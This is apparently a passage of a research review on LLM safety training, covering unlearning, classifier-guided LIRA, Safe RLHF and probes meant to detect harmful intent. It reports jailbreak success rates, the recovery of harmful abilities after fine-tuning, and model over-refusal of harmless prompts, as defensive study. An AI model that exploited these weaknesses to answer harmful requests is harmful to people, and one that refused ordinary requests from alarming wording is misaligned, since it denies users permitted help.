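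$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_u\right) - T \log V.$$

Here $p_u$ gives every word-piece the same probability, $V$ is the number of word-pieces in the vocabulary and $T$ is the length of the text. Unlike the loss for a fixed forget set, this loss has a minimum, reached when the model chooses every word-piece with equal probability. With a vocabulary of four and a text of one word-piece, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a loss of about −0.94, and equal probabilities give the minimum of about −1.39. Ordinary training on the medical examples preserves the model's ability to answer them.

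When the model's predictions for an input are close enough to random, the system returns a fixed refusal. On one set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time against the original Llama 3.2 1B, 21.0% after standard unlearning with 40,000 harmful examples, and 0.0% after Exclusive Unlearning. The average score on four medical tests fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%.

With this method, the model loses most of its other abilities. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%. Sasaki and colleagues intend this loss, and recommend the method only for specialized uses in which the model will receive no further training. When they then fine-tuned a model on 400 ordinary instructions, the attack success rate rose to about 40%, so the harmful abilities were still there.

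A developer can therefore do without matched pairs by giving up on preserving nearby harmless knowledge. It is less clear whether the method can separate harmful from harmless requests within the retained domain. In a plot of one model's activations, the harmful test prompts lay far from the medical ones, and Sasaki and colleagues offer this as the reason the model forgot the harmful prompts so reliably. General questions about health and biology lay closer to the medical prompts, and the model often continued to answer them. A harmful medical request, such as one about poisoning a patient, might well lie in the same region and get an answer too. Matched pairs would be most useful for such requests, which the general sets of harmful prompts in the experiments don't specifically test.

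### Varying the match alone

None of these four studies varies only how closely the harmful and harmless examples match in meaning and reports the effect on nearby harmless knowledge. RepSelect comes closest by swapping retain sets, but it gives no figures for the swap and doesn't include a distant set. Peleg and colleagues also tested a narrower kind of matching, pairing each forget question with a retain question of the same format, such as fill-in-the-blank. They report that this improved all the methods, which is evidence for matching format but not for matching subject or concept.

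A better test would follow Xue and colleagues' experiment on refusal, which compared harmless rewrites at several levels of similarity. Researchers would keep the forget set, the unlearning method and the number of retain examples the same, have one source write all the harmless examples, and vary only how similar each one is to its harmful partner. They would measure both forgetting under varied questions and accuracy on harmless questions close to the forget set. For some dangerous knowledge, a suitable partner may not exist, because there is no obvious response for the model to give in place of the dangerous answer.

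## How can a classifier take the place of the pairs?

The paired version of LIRA needs a benign partner for every malign instruction, and these pairs take a lot of work to make. Easley and Farquhar point to a harder problem with dangerous knowledge. A developer can easily give an example of a bioweapons answer the model shouldn't produce, but can't easily say how the same model would have answered if it had never learned about bioweapons. It might have guessed, admitted ignorance or confused the question with another one.

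One solution is to choose a response and train the model towards it. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, move the model's activations for unwanted content to regions that express an inability to answer. Easley and Farquhar train a classifier to recognize malign instructions from the model's activations, then train the model to lower the classifier's score, which requires no target response.

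### What a score leaves open

The response to the benign partner in a pair serves as a target for what the model should have done. A classifier gives one number for the whole instruction. A high number indicates that something is wrong, and its gradient shows how to change the representation to lower it fastest, but neither specifies a suitable response.

Suppose a representation has only two components and the classifier's score is the first one. A malign instruction has the representation (6, 1). If the developer had a benign partner for it, with the representation (−4, 3), the developer would know that the model responds well at that point. The classifier gives the same score to (−4, 3), (−4, 1) and (−4, −50). Its gradient affects only the first component, so training might move the malign instruction to (−4, 1). If many benign instructions have representations near that point, the later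 layers will probably produce a sensible response. If none do, the response could be nonsense.

Using a classifier saves the developer only the work of finding a partner and a response for each malign instruction. The developer still needs harmless examples, because the classifier has to learn from both malign and harmless ones. The shortcut argument also applies here. If the two kinds of example differ in form, the classifier can succeed by detecting the form, and training the model against the classifier would change how the model represents that form.

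Some methods don't need a separate classifier. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model itself to classify whether text relates to an unwanted concept, and trains the model to make such text less likely.

### The training loop

Easley and Farquhar divide the language model into two parts. The first, $g_\theta$, turns an instruction into a representation, and the remaining layers turn the representation into a response. They describe $g_\theta$ as the first two-thirds of the layers, although in the cybersecurity experiment with Gemma 2 9B the classifier takes the output of the 25th of 42 layers as input. The classifier $c_\phi$ returns a raw score, which can be any number, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts it into a probability that the instruction is malign.

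This classifier is much larger than a typical probe. It has 14 layers, a third as many as the language model, and its starting parameters are copies of those in the model's next 14 layers. Training then alternates between the classifier and the model:

1. With the language model frozen, the classifier learns to separate malign from benign instructions until its error falls below a set threshold.
2. With the classifier frozen, the aligning layers (here the 10th to the 25th) take one step that lowers the scores of malign instructions while preserving the model's behaviour on benign ones.
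3. The classifier trains again on the updated model's representations, and the cycle repeats until the model does badly enough on the questions it should no longer be able to answer.

The loss in the second step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_s\, \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} c_\phi\!\left(g_\theta(m)\right) + \lambda_r\, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(f_{\theta_0}(b)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(b)\right),$$

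where $M$ is a batch of malign instructions, $B$ is a batch of benign texts, and $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_r$ are weights. The first term is the suppression loss. The second is the same kind of retain loss as in the paired version. Without it, the aligning layers could lower the score by giving every instruction the same representation, which would destroy the model's ability to answer anything.

Retraining the classifier matters because each update changes the malign representations. The old classifier may stop recognizing them even if they still contain everything the later layers need to produce the dangerous answer. A newly trained classifier can detect differences that remain.

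The suppression loss doesn't need the stop-gradient rules of the paired version. The classifier reads activations only at the instruction's positions, and the model computes these without using the response, so the training signal can't come from the response.

### Gradient reversal

The idea of training a network against a classifier of its own activations is about a decade old. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted to use labelled examples from one source to classify unlabelled examples from another. For instance, a developer might have labelled film reviews and want to classify book reviews. If the network's features don't reveal whether a review is about a film or a book, a rule learned from film reviews is more likely to work on book reviews.

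Their network has a feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$, a label predictor, and a domain classifier with parameters $\theta_d$ that tries to identify the source of each example. Let $\mathcal{L}_y$ be the label predictor's loss and $\mathcal{L}_d$ the domain classifier's. With a learning rate $\mu$ and a weight $\lambda$, the updates to the feature extractor and the domain classifier are

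$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_d}.$$

The domain classifier's updates reduce its own loss. Because of the minus sign inside the brackets, the feature extractor's updates increase that loss while reducing the label predictor's loss. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier makes both updates possible in one ordinary training step. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass.

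In a toy experiment, Ganin and colleagues used 300 labelled points in two interlocking crescents and 300 unlabelled points in the same arrangement rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the labelled points accurately but did not fully adapt to the rotated ones. The network with gradient reversal classified both sets perfectly.

Gradient reversal changes the features of both sources until they look alike, whereas classifier-guided LIRA lowers the scores of the malign instructions and uses the retain loss to preserve the model's behaviour on benign ones. LIRA is therefore closer to the method in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017), which keeps the representations of one source fixed and trains those of the other to match. Tzeng and colleagues warn that training may oscillate if both sets of representations can change, because the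 classifier can respond to a perfect match by reversing its predictions.

Another difference is that Ganin and colleagues train the classifier and the features together, whereas Easley and Farquhar train the classifier first and then the model. They report, without giving figures, that gradient reversal worked less well, and suggest that the size of the gradients is the cause. An obviously malign representation needs the largest change, but the classifier has little left to learn from it, so its loss gives the model only a small gradient.

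### Gradients at a raw score of 6

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be an instruction's raw score and $p = \sigma(s)$ its probability of being malign. At $s = 6$,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6}} \approx 0.9975.$$

The classifier's loss on a malign instruction is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to the raw score $s$ has size $1 - p$, or about 0.0025. Gradient reversal changes the sign of this slope but not its size. Using the probability $p$ as the loss doesn't help, because its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is also about 0.0025. Using the raw score gives a slope of exactly 1. Another option is to invert the labels, so that the model minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, the loss for the label "benign". The slope is then $p$, or about 0.9975.

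The table shows how strongly each of these losses pushes the raw score down.

| Raw score | Probability | Gradient reversal | Probability as loss | Inverted labels | Raw score as loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1 |

Gradient reversal pushes more than 350 times as hard on a malign instruction with a score of −2, which the classifier already labels benign, as on one with a score of 6. Inverted labels instead push hardest on the most obviously malign instructions, and less hard as their scores fall.

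Easley and Farquhar's paper is inconsistent about which suppression loss they used. In the main text, the loss is the classifier's probability that the instruction is malign, but in the detailed algorithm listing it is the average raw score. At a score of 6, the gradient from the raw score is about 400 times as large as the gradient from the probability, so a developer who followed the main text could end up with a much weaker method.

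Whether the loss is the probability or the raw score also affects the argument for separate phases. If it were the probability, separate phases would not fix the small gradients and could make them smaller, because a classifier trained to convergence tends to give more extreme scores. If it is the raw score, the small gradients disappear because of the choice of loss, not the phases. The comparison with gradient reversal would then have changed both the schedule and the loss, so it couldn't show which mattered.

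Easley and Farquhar used an optimizer that rescales gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean slow training. But the optimizer receives only the sum of the gradients, so it can't restore the balance between obvious and borderline instructions, or between the suppression loss and the retain loss.

Researchers knew about small gradients long before LIRA. Ganin and colleagues mention the problem and say that an existing remedy would work with their method. Tzeng and colleagues explain that the gradient can vanish when the classifier learns quickly, and they use inverted labels to avoid this. Simultaneous training with inverted labels would therefore be a fairer baseline for LIRA.

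A disadvantage of the raw score is that, like the forget loss in gradient difference, it has no lower bound, so the model can keep reducing the loss after an instruction already looks benign. The retain loss, retraining the classifier and choosing when to stop all limit this. Easley and Farquhar gave the retain loss a weight of 33.6 in the cybersecurity experiment and 49.1 on TOFU, compared with 1 in the paired version. These large weights are consistent with the suppression loss needing a strong counterweight.

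### Results on dangerous and fictitious knowledge

Easley and Farquhar tested the method on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and on TOFU. They found the WMDP training documents too messy to use directly, since many were mostly menus and other stray web page text, so they had Gemini 2.0 Flash discard the poor documents and write three to five questions with answers from each of the rest.

The table compares classifier-guided LIRA with gradient difference and RMU. Accuracy is measured on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subject. "Error" is the average negative log-probability of the correct written answer, so a rise means the model is less likely to write that answer. All figures are changes from the original model.

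| Model and method | Accuracy on forget questions (points) | Error on forget answers | Error on retain answers | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WMDP cyber, Gemma 2 9B** | | | | |
| LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| **WMDP cyber, Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
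| RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **TOFU, Gemma 2 9B** | | | | |
| LIRA | −19.8 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gradient difference | −1.3 | +29.8 | +4.6 | +0.9 |
| RMU | −21.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Gradient difference made the models very unlikely to write the correct answers, but they still picked those answers from a list almost as often as before. It also made their answers on the retain set worse. The forgetting would have seemed very successful in a test that used only written answers.

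The comparison between LIRA and RMU is closer. RMU lowered accuracy slightly more on Gemma, on both WMDP and TOFU, while LIRA lowered it more on Llama. However, LIRA had a much larger effect on written answers. If the error is measured in natural logarithms per word-piece, as is usual, a rise of 5.4 makes each word-piece of the correct answer about 220 times less likely on average, while a rise of 1.7 makes it about 5.5 times less likely.

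A bigger rise isn't always better, since a model that didn't know the answer would still predict many of the answer's ordinary words. Easley and Farquhar's stronger criticism of RMU is that its responses often contained nonsense, such as long strings built around the word "of". They base this on examples and don't report how often it happened. LIRA didn't make Gemma forget more by the multiple-choice measure, so its main advantage on Gemma may be that the model still writes coherent text.

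Easley and Farquhar also plotted the representations of forget and retain questions along the direction that best separated them before training. The two groups overlapped almost completely after LIRA but not after RMU. This supports their account of how the method works, but representations that overlap along one direction can still differ along others. Training a new classifier on the final representations would be a stricter check. Ganin and colleagues convert the error rate $\varepsilon$ of such a classifier into a distance, $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes.

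### The 30% floor

Gemma 2 9B answered 58% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly before training and about 37% afterwards. Guessing among four options would give 25%, but Easley and Farquhar argue that a well-targeted method should not lower accuracy that far. They read a sample of 128 questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One of the 20 asks which command changes a file's permissions.

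If the model guessed on the other 108 questions and still got 58% of the harmless ones right, its accuracy would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

The harmless questions tend to be basic, so the original model may do better on them than on the rest. If it got all 20 right, the result would be about 37%. LIRA's result is therefore at the top of the 30% to 37% range, and RMU's, about 34%, is within it. The abstract describes LIRA's forgetting on WMDP cyber as "optimal", but by this standard RMU's accuracy on Gemma is at least as good.

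Overall accuracy also can't show whether the model forgot the dangerous material but kept the harmless material. A model that answered all the harmless questions correctly and guessed on the dangerous ones would score about 37%, but so would one that had forgotten much of both. Separate scores for the two groups would distinguish these cases, although 20 questions would give only a rough estimate.

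The 37% also depends on when training stopped. Under the settings for the LIRA runs, training continues while accuracy is at least 38%, so a final figure just below 38% is expected. The result shows that LIRA can reach this level without measurable damage to the retain set, but not that accuracy would have stayed there if training had continued. Accuracy also fluctuates during training, so a run that stops as soon as it drops below a threshold tends to end at a low point. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge this effect when explaining the sudden improvement at the end of their plots. The baselines had a different stopping rule, which ended a run if the error on the retain set became too high.

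This test is harder than many in the field because the retain set covers general computing, which is closer to cybersecurity than most of MMLU is. Easley and Farquhar suggest that this is one reason the baselines did worse than in other studies. But harmless questions about how to detect an intrusion or patch a vulnerable program are much closer to the forget set than general computing is, and Peleg and colleagues found that models lost the most accuracy on the closest questions. The results don't show whether classifier-guided LIRA preserves that kind of knowledge.

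Easley and Farquhar say that the dangerous knowledge may still be in the model even if the model can't express it, and that the method won't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

### Why TOFU suits a classifier badly

A classifier works best when the examples in each class have something in common. Offensive cybersecurity questions share subjects and goals, so a model probably already represents them somewhat differently from questions about file compression. On TOFU, however, the developer has to make the model forget 20 of 200 fictitious authors, chosen arbitrarily. Nothing about an author's nationality, genre or life indicates whether the author is in the forget set, so the classifier has to memorize which authors belong to it.

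Easley and Farquhar expect this to be close to a worst case for their method and a good case for RMU, which trains earlier layers, where the model can learn to recognize particular names and send their representations to the random target. Classifiers can also be used to steer a generative model away from a forget set, but Block and Shakkottai's *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) reports that this can fail when the forget set is narrow and concentrated and samples are limited.

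LIRA nevertheless did almost as well as RMU on TOFU. Its classifier had 16 layers copied from the language model, which was probably enough to memorize 20 authors. Easley and Farquhar also removed the questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the authors, so accuracy is unlikely to have fallen because the model got worse at guessing in general.

The result shows that training against a classifier can work even when the classifier has memorized its examples. It provides little evidence about whether a classifier can recognize malign requests in general, because the test covers the same 20 authors as the training. A classifier used for safety has to recognize harmful requests that aren't in its training data, and memorization can't help with those.

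### Why this is not yet a replacement for pairs

Easley and Farquhar tested the classifier version only on unlearning and used pairs for jailbreaks and backdoors, so no experiment compares the two on the same task. The low refusal rates they report for benign requests also come from models trained on pairs. They report no over-refusal rate for models trained against the classifier, and their unlearning tests could not have provided one because the tests measure whether the model knows the answer, not whether it refuses.

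Adapting the method to jailbreaks would require more than new data. In unlearning, the model can treat a dangerous question as an ordinary question about computing, as long as it doesn't give the dangerous answer. With a jailbreak, the model needs to recognize that the request is harmful to refuse it. Lowering an intent classifier's score might remove the information that leads the model to refuse, and it might then comply.

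The paired version avoids this problem because the "benign" partner of a jailbreak is a plain harmful request that the model refuses. To do the same job, a classifier would have to distinguish successful jailbreaks from refused requests, and training would move the jailbreaks towards the refused requests. It would detect attempts to get past the model's refusals, not malicious intent, since the intent is harmful in both groups. The developer would still need examples of both but would not have to match them in pairs.

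Researchers could use the existing jailbreak data to test whether a classifier can replace the pairs. They would train one model on the pairs and another against a classifier trained on the same instructions without the pairing. Both models would use the same retain data and the same number of updates. The comparison should include attacks that were not in either model's training data and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest.

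### Scores as rewards

A classifier's score can also replace a target response in reinforcement learning, where the model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known early example for safety is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which extends reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses human judgements to train a reward model $R$, which scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model $C$, which scores how harmful it is. Both models take the prompt and the response as input, so the cost model is not an intent classifier.

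Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and separately ranked responses to the same prompt by harmfulness. The loss for the cost model uses both kinds of judgement:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(z_1 C(y_1)\right) + \log \sigma\!\left(z_2 C(y_2)\right)\right].$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful of two responses, and $z$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the other. The second pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

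Ideally, no response would have a positive cost. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to enforce for every possible response, so they constrain the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x, y)\right] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the constraint is. They turn this into a single objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

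$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\right)\right].$$

$\lambda$ rises when the average cost is too high, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the constraint holds, so that training can concentrate on helpfulness. But some responses can still be seriously unsafe when the average meets the constraint. With $d = 0$, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 would satisfy it, because their average is −0.3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, HC-RLHF, that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee of safety.

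Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Because people made these judgements, the improvement was more than a better score from the cost model used in training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model.

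Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier and using its raw scores as the cost. This improved harmlessness much less, probably because the labels show only whether a response is safe, while the rankings also show which of two unsafe responses is worse, so a model that still gives unsafe answers can learn to make them less harmful.

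## Do these classifiers detect malicious intent?

These classifiers mostly do not detect malicious intent. The simplest ones respond largely to wording and sentence form, and the better ones estimate how much harm an answer could do. A classifier given only the prompt cannot detect a purpose that the prompt doesn't reveal. The name "intent classifier" is therefore misleading, although a classifier that estimates likely harm accurately could still be useful in safety training.

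### Topic, wording, consequence and purpose

The harmful and harmless prompts in a training set usually differ in several ways at once. They differ in topic, such as weapons or cookery, and in wording, which includes both alarming words and the structure of the sentence. They also differ in their likely consequence, meaning what someone could do with a full answer, and in the purpose of the person asking. These differences usually occur together, so a classifier can score well by detecting any one of them. They come apart in requests such as these:

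| Request | Dangerous topic | Alarming wording | Harmful consequence | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Which treaty bans nerve agents? | Yes | Slightly | No | Unlikely |
| I'm going to rob my bank. When does it open? | Yes | Yes | Slight | Stated |
| Write a friendly email asking customers to reply with their passwords. | No | No | Yes | Likely |
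| How do I open a lock without the key? | Slightly | No | Sometimes | Unknown |

A developer doesn't always need to know the purpose of a request. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so the likely consequences are a better guide to whether a model should provide them. Purpose matters most for requests like the one about the lock, where the same answer helps both a burglar and someone who has lost a key.

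### When the purpose is not in the prompt

Suppose that 1,000 people send exactly the same question about opening a lock, and 20 of them plan a burglary. A classifier that reads only the question has to give all 1,000 the same score $s$. If $q$ is the share who mean harm, the classifier's average loss on this question is

$$L(s) = -q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s).$$

The slope of $L$ is zero at $s = q$, so the best possible score is 0.02. That score gives an average loss of about 0.10, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5. A larger or better-trained model can't improve on 0.02, because its input doesn't contain the information that separates the burglars from the others.

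No threshold separates the 20 burglars from the 980 harmless users, because the classifier passes all of them if the threshold is above 0.02 and flags all of them if it is lower. A calibrated score is still useful, since a developer could decide that a 2% chance of harm is acceptable for questions about locks but not for questions about explosives. That decision depends on how bad the harm would be and doesn't require the classifier to identify which users are malicious.

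More information can help. Suppose 30% of the burglars had earlier asked when their neighbours would be away, and only 1% of the others had. For a user who had asked this, the probability of harmful purpose would rise to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.30}{0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.38.$$

An explanation in the prompt is weaker evidence, because anyone can write one. If every burglar adds "I'm locked out of my own house", their prompts are again identical to those of people who really are locked out.

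People also find it hard to judge purpose from a prompt alone. For the AIMS dataset, *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) selected 1,275 prompts that a set of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators read each prompt, wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted, and judged whether the request was harmful. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotation, they agreed only moderately on harm (kappa = 0.55). Their labels matched those in the source dataset for 72% of prompts.

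Agreement would be higher on ordinary prompts, since these prompts were chosen because they were difficult. Some of the disagreement may also be about what counts as harmful rather than what the user wanted. Even so, the "correct" label for such a prompt is one person's guess about a stranger's intent, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to predict those guesses.

### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

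Many harmful prompts contain evidence of harm, so a classifier could in principle detect it. *False Sense of Security* tests whether probes detect it. The researchers recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each prompt in seven language models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, then trained a support vector machine on these activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The table gives the range of results across the models and datasets in each test.

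| Test prompts | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | over 98% |
| Harmful prompts from HarmBench, not used in training | 0% to 31% |
| Harmful prompts from AdvBench, not used in training | 0% to 43% |
| Harmless prompts from Dolly, not used in training | 79% to 95% |
| Harmless rewrites that keep the sentence structure | 8% to 37% |
| The same rewrites after paraphrasing | 83% to 100% |
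| Safe prompts from XSTest | 20% to 60% |

For the tests on unfamiliar datasets, the probes were trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other collections. They labelled most new prompts harmless, whether or not they were. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful ones, so a badly placed threshold cannot be the only cause. Larger models did not solve the problem. With one of the training sets, the probe caught 29% of the HarmBench prompts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

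A likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands. The probe, like the language model, may have learned a shortcut. If it treated questions as malicious and commands as harmless, it would do very well on its own data and miss nearly everything in HarmBench.

The researchers also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words. On familiar data, most classifiers using single words or pairs of words were over 95% accurate, though a few fell as low as 84%. These results show that the usual test is too easy to distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects vocabulary, but they don't prove that the probes rely on words too.

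### Harmless rewrites

In a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each prompt with something harmless while preserving its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts labelled between 63% and 92% of these rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their structure, the probes classified at least 83% of the paraphrases correctly.

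The rewrites are good evidence that the probes react to something other than harm, but weaker evidence that sentence structure is the cause. This is because GPT-4o was also told to choose replacement words that looked or sounded like the originals, which made some rewrites strange English.

The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. Probes of this kind tend to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless, so they would score well on any set of unfamiliar harmless prompts. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have been a useful check. If the probes had then missed most of them, that would have shown that they were relying on the old sentence patterns.

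The alarming words in XSTest's safe prompts caused errors as well, with false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

Changing the probe's design made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models detected between 23% and 46% of the AdvBench prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the harmless rewrites as the support vector machine. Probes on models without instruction or safety training gave similar results, so the failure doesn't come from that training. However, all these variants learned from unmatched data, and none of the main experiments included the obvious remedy of adding the harmless rewrites to the training set.

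### Asking the model directly

When simply asked whether each prompt was safe, three of the same language models were right about at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset (AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly). In these datasets, alarming words alone are a strong clue to which prompts are harmful, so the result doesn't show that the models did more than recognize such words.

Results on XSTest are more informative. Ferrao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the XSTest prompts, and its F1 score was 0.904. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Flagging all 450 prompts would score 0.62. A probe that caught every unsafe prompt but flagged 40% of the safe ones, the lowest rate that *False Sense of Security* reports, would score 0.80. The comparison is rough because Ferrao and colleagues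 chose the best of several prompts for the model. Still, Llama 3.1 8B can evidently separate many of these cases, so its activations contain information that the probes failed to use.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The difficulty may come partly from the position at which the probe reads the model's activations. Chat software adds fixed markers after the user's instruction to show that the user has finished and the model should reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last of these markers, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find out what the activations at each position represent, they examined harmful instructions that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

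For each position and each layer $l$, they averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused, giving $\boldsymbol{\mu}^l_{1}$, and of harmless instructions that it answered, giving $\boldsymbol{\mu}^l_{0}$. A new instruction with activations $\mathbf{h}^l$ then gets the score

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(\mathbf{h}^l, \boldsymbol{\mu}^l_{1}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}^l, \boldsymbol{\mu}^l_{0})\right],$$

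where $L$ is the number of layers. A positive score means that the instruction is closer to the refused harmful group.

At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful instructions that the model had answered were mostly closer to the harmful group, and activations for harmless instructions that it had refused were mostly closer to the harmless group. At the last marker the pattern reversed, so the activations there mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. A probe trained at that position could predict the model's refusals, including the mistaken ones, instead of detecting harm.

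The researchers also took the difference between the two averages at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and added one or the other to the activations of harmless instructions. At the best layer of Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of these instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. Since both directions cause refusals, this doesn't show that they do different things.

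To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each instruction whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless instruction, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses the instruction, not just its opening word.

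The result concerns harm rather than purpose, because the question was whether the prompt *could* cause harm, which someone can answer without knowing what the user wants. The harmfulness direction also varied between categories of harm, while the refusal direction stayed much the same, which suggests that the harmfulness direction partly represents topic. Some jailbreaks reduced the signs of refusal and left the harmfulness score high, but framing could also affect that score, as prompts that used persuasion sometimes lowered it.

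### Semantic risk and outcome risk

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) test whether models respond to wording or to likely consequences in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*. Each request in their benchmark has a background sentence and a question. The background sets how alarming the request sounds (semantic risk), and the question sets how much harm the answer could do (outcome risk). GPT-4o wrote 150 groups of four requests, one for each combination of high and low semantic and outcome risk, and the researchers filtered them by hand.

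Models often responded to the wording when the two kinds of risk differed. Llama 3 8B refused 65% of the harmless questions with alarming backgrounds and answered 18% of the harmful questions with innocent ones. Gemma 3 12B refused 18% of these harmless questions and answered 69% of the harmful ones. None of the 12 models had a low error rate on both types of question.

The activations contained better information about risk than the responses did. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B using only requests where the two kinds of risk agreed, so a probe could have learned to use either. They then tested the probes on requests where the risks disagreed. The probes identified outcome risk poorly in the early layers and almost always correctly in the middle layers, but their accuracy fell again in the later layers.

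This seems to contradict *False Sense of Security*, whose middle-layer probes also failed on new data. The training data probably explains the difference. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, one model wrote the harmful and harmless questions on the same topics and in the same neutral style, so the probes could rely much less on topic and style. The test was also easier, because all the prompts came from the same benchmark. If each group uses the same harmful question with both backgrounds, as the design suggests, the probes may have seen the test questions during training. The experiment shows that a probe can ignore an alarming background, but not that it would recognize harm in prompts from other sources.

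Teaching a model to reason about consequences helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 responses that reason about what could happen if the model complied. On requests where the risks did not match, the share of harmful ones it answered fell from 60.6% to 16.7%, but the share of harmless ones it refused rose from 26.0% to 53.2%. Training on ordinary safety reasoning gave 19.5% and 55.0%, so the focus on consequences accounts for an improvement of only two or three points. Even that improvement may have another cause, because the paper names a larger model as the source of the reasoning about consequences.

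Unlike an intent classifier, the benchmark also disregards the user's intent. The background sentence includes that intent, but the correct response depends only on the question. A model that learned these labels perfectly would tell a self-declared bank robber when the bank opens. That may be reasonable, since the information is public, but OpenAI's safe-completion training has the model refuse users who state a clear intent to do harm. A developer has to choose between these policies before labelling any examples.

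### Guard models

Guard models are much larger than probes and are trained on far more varied data, so they might avoid these failures. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with their own classifier, Latent Guard, which flags an instruction if its harmfulness score is positive. They tested both on prompts that the language model had handled wrongly, and the ranges cover the three models.

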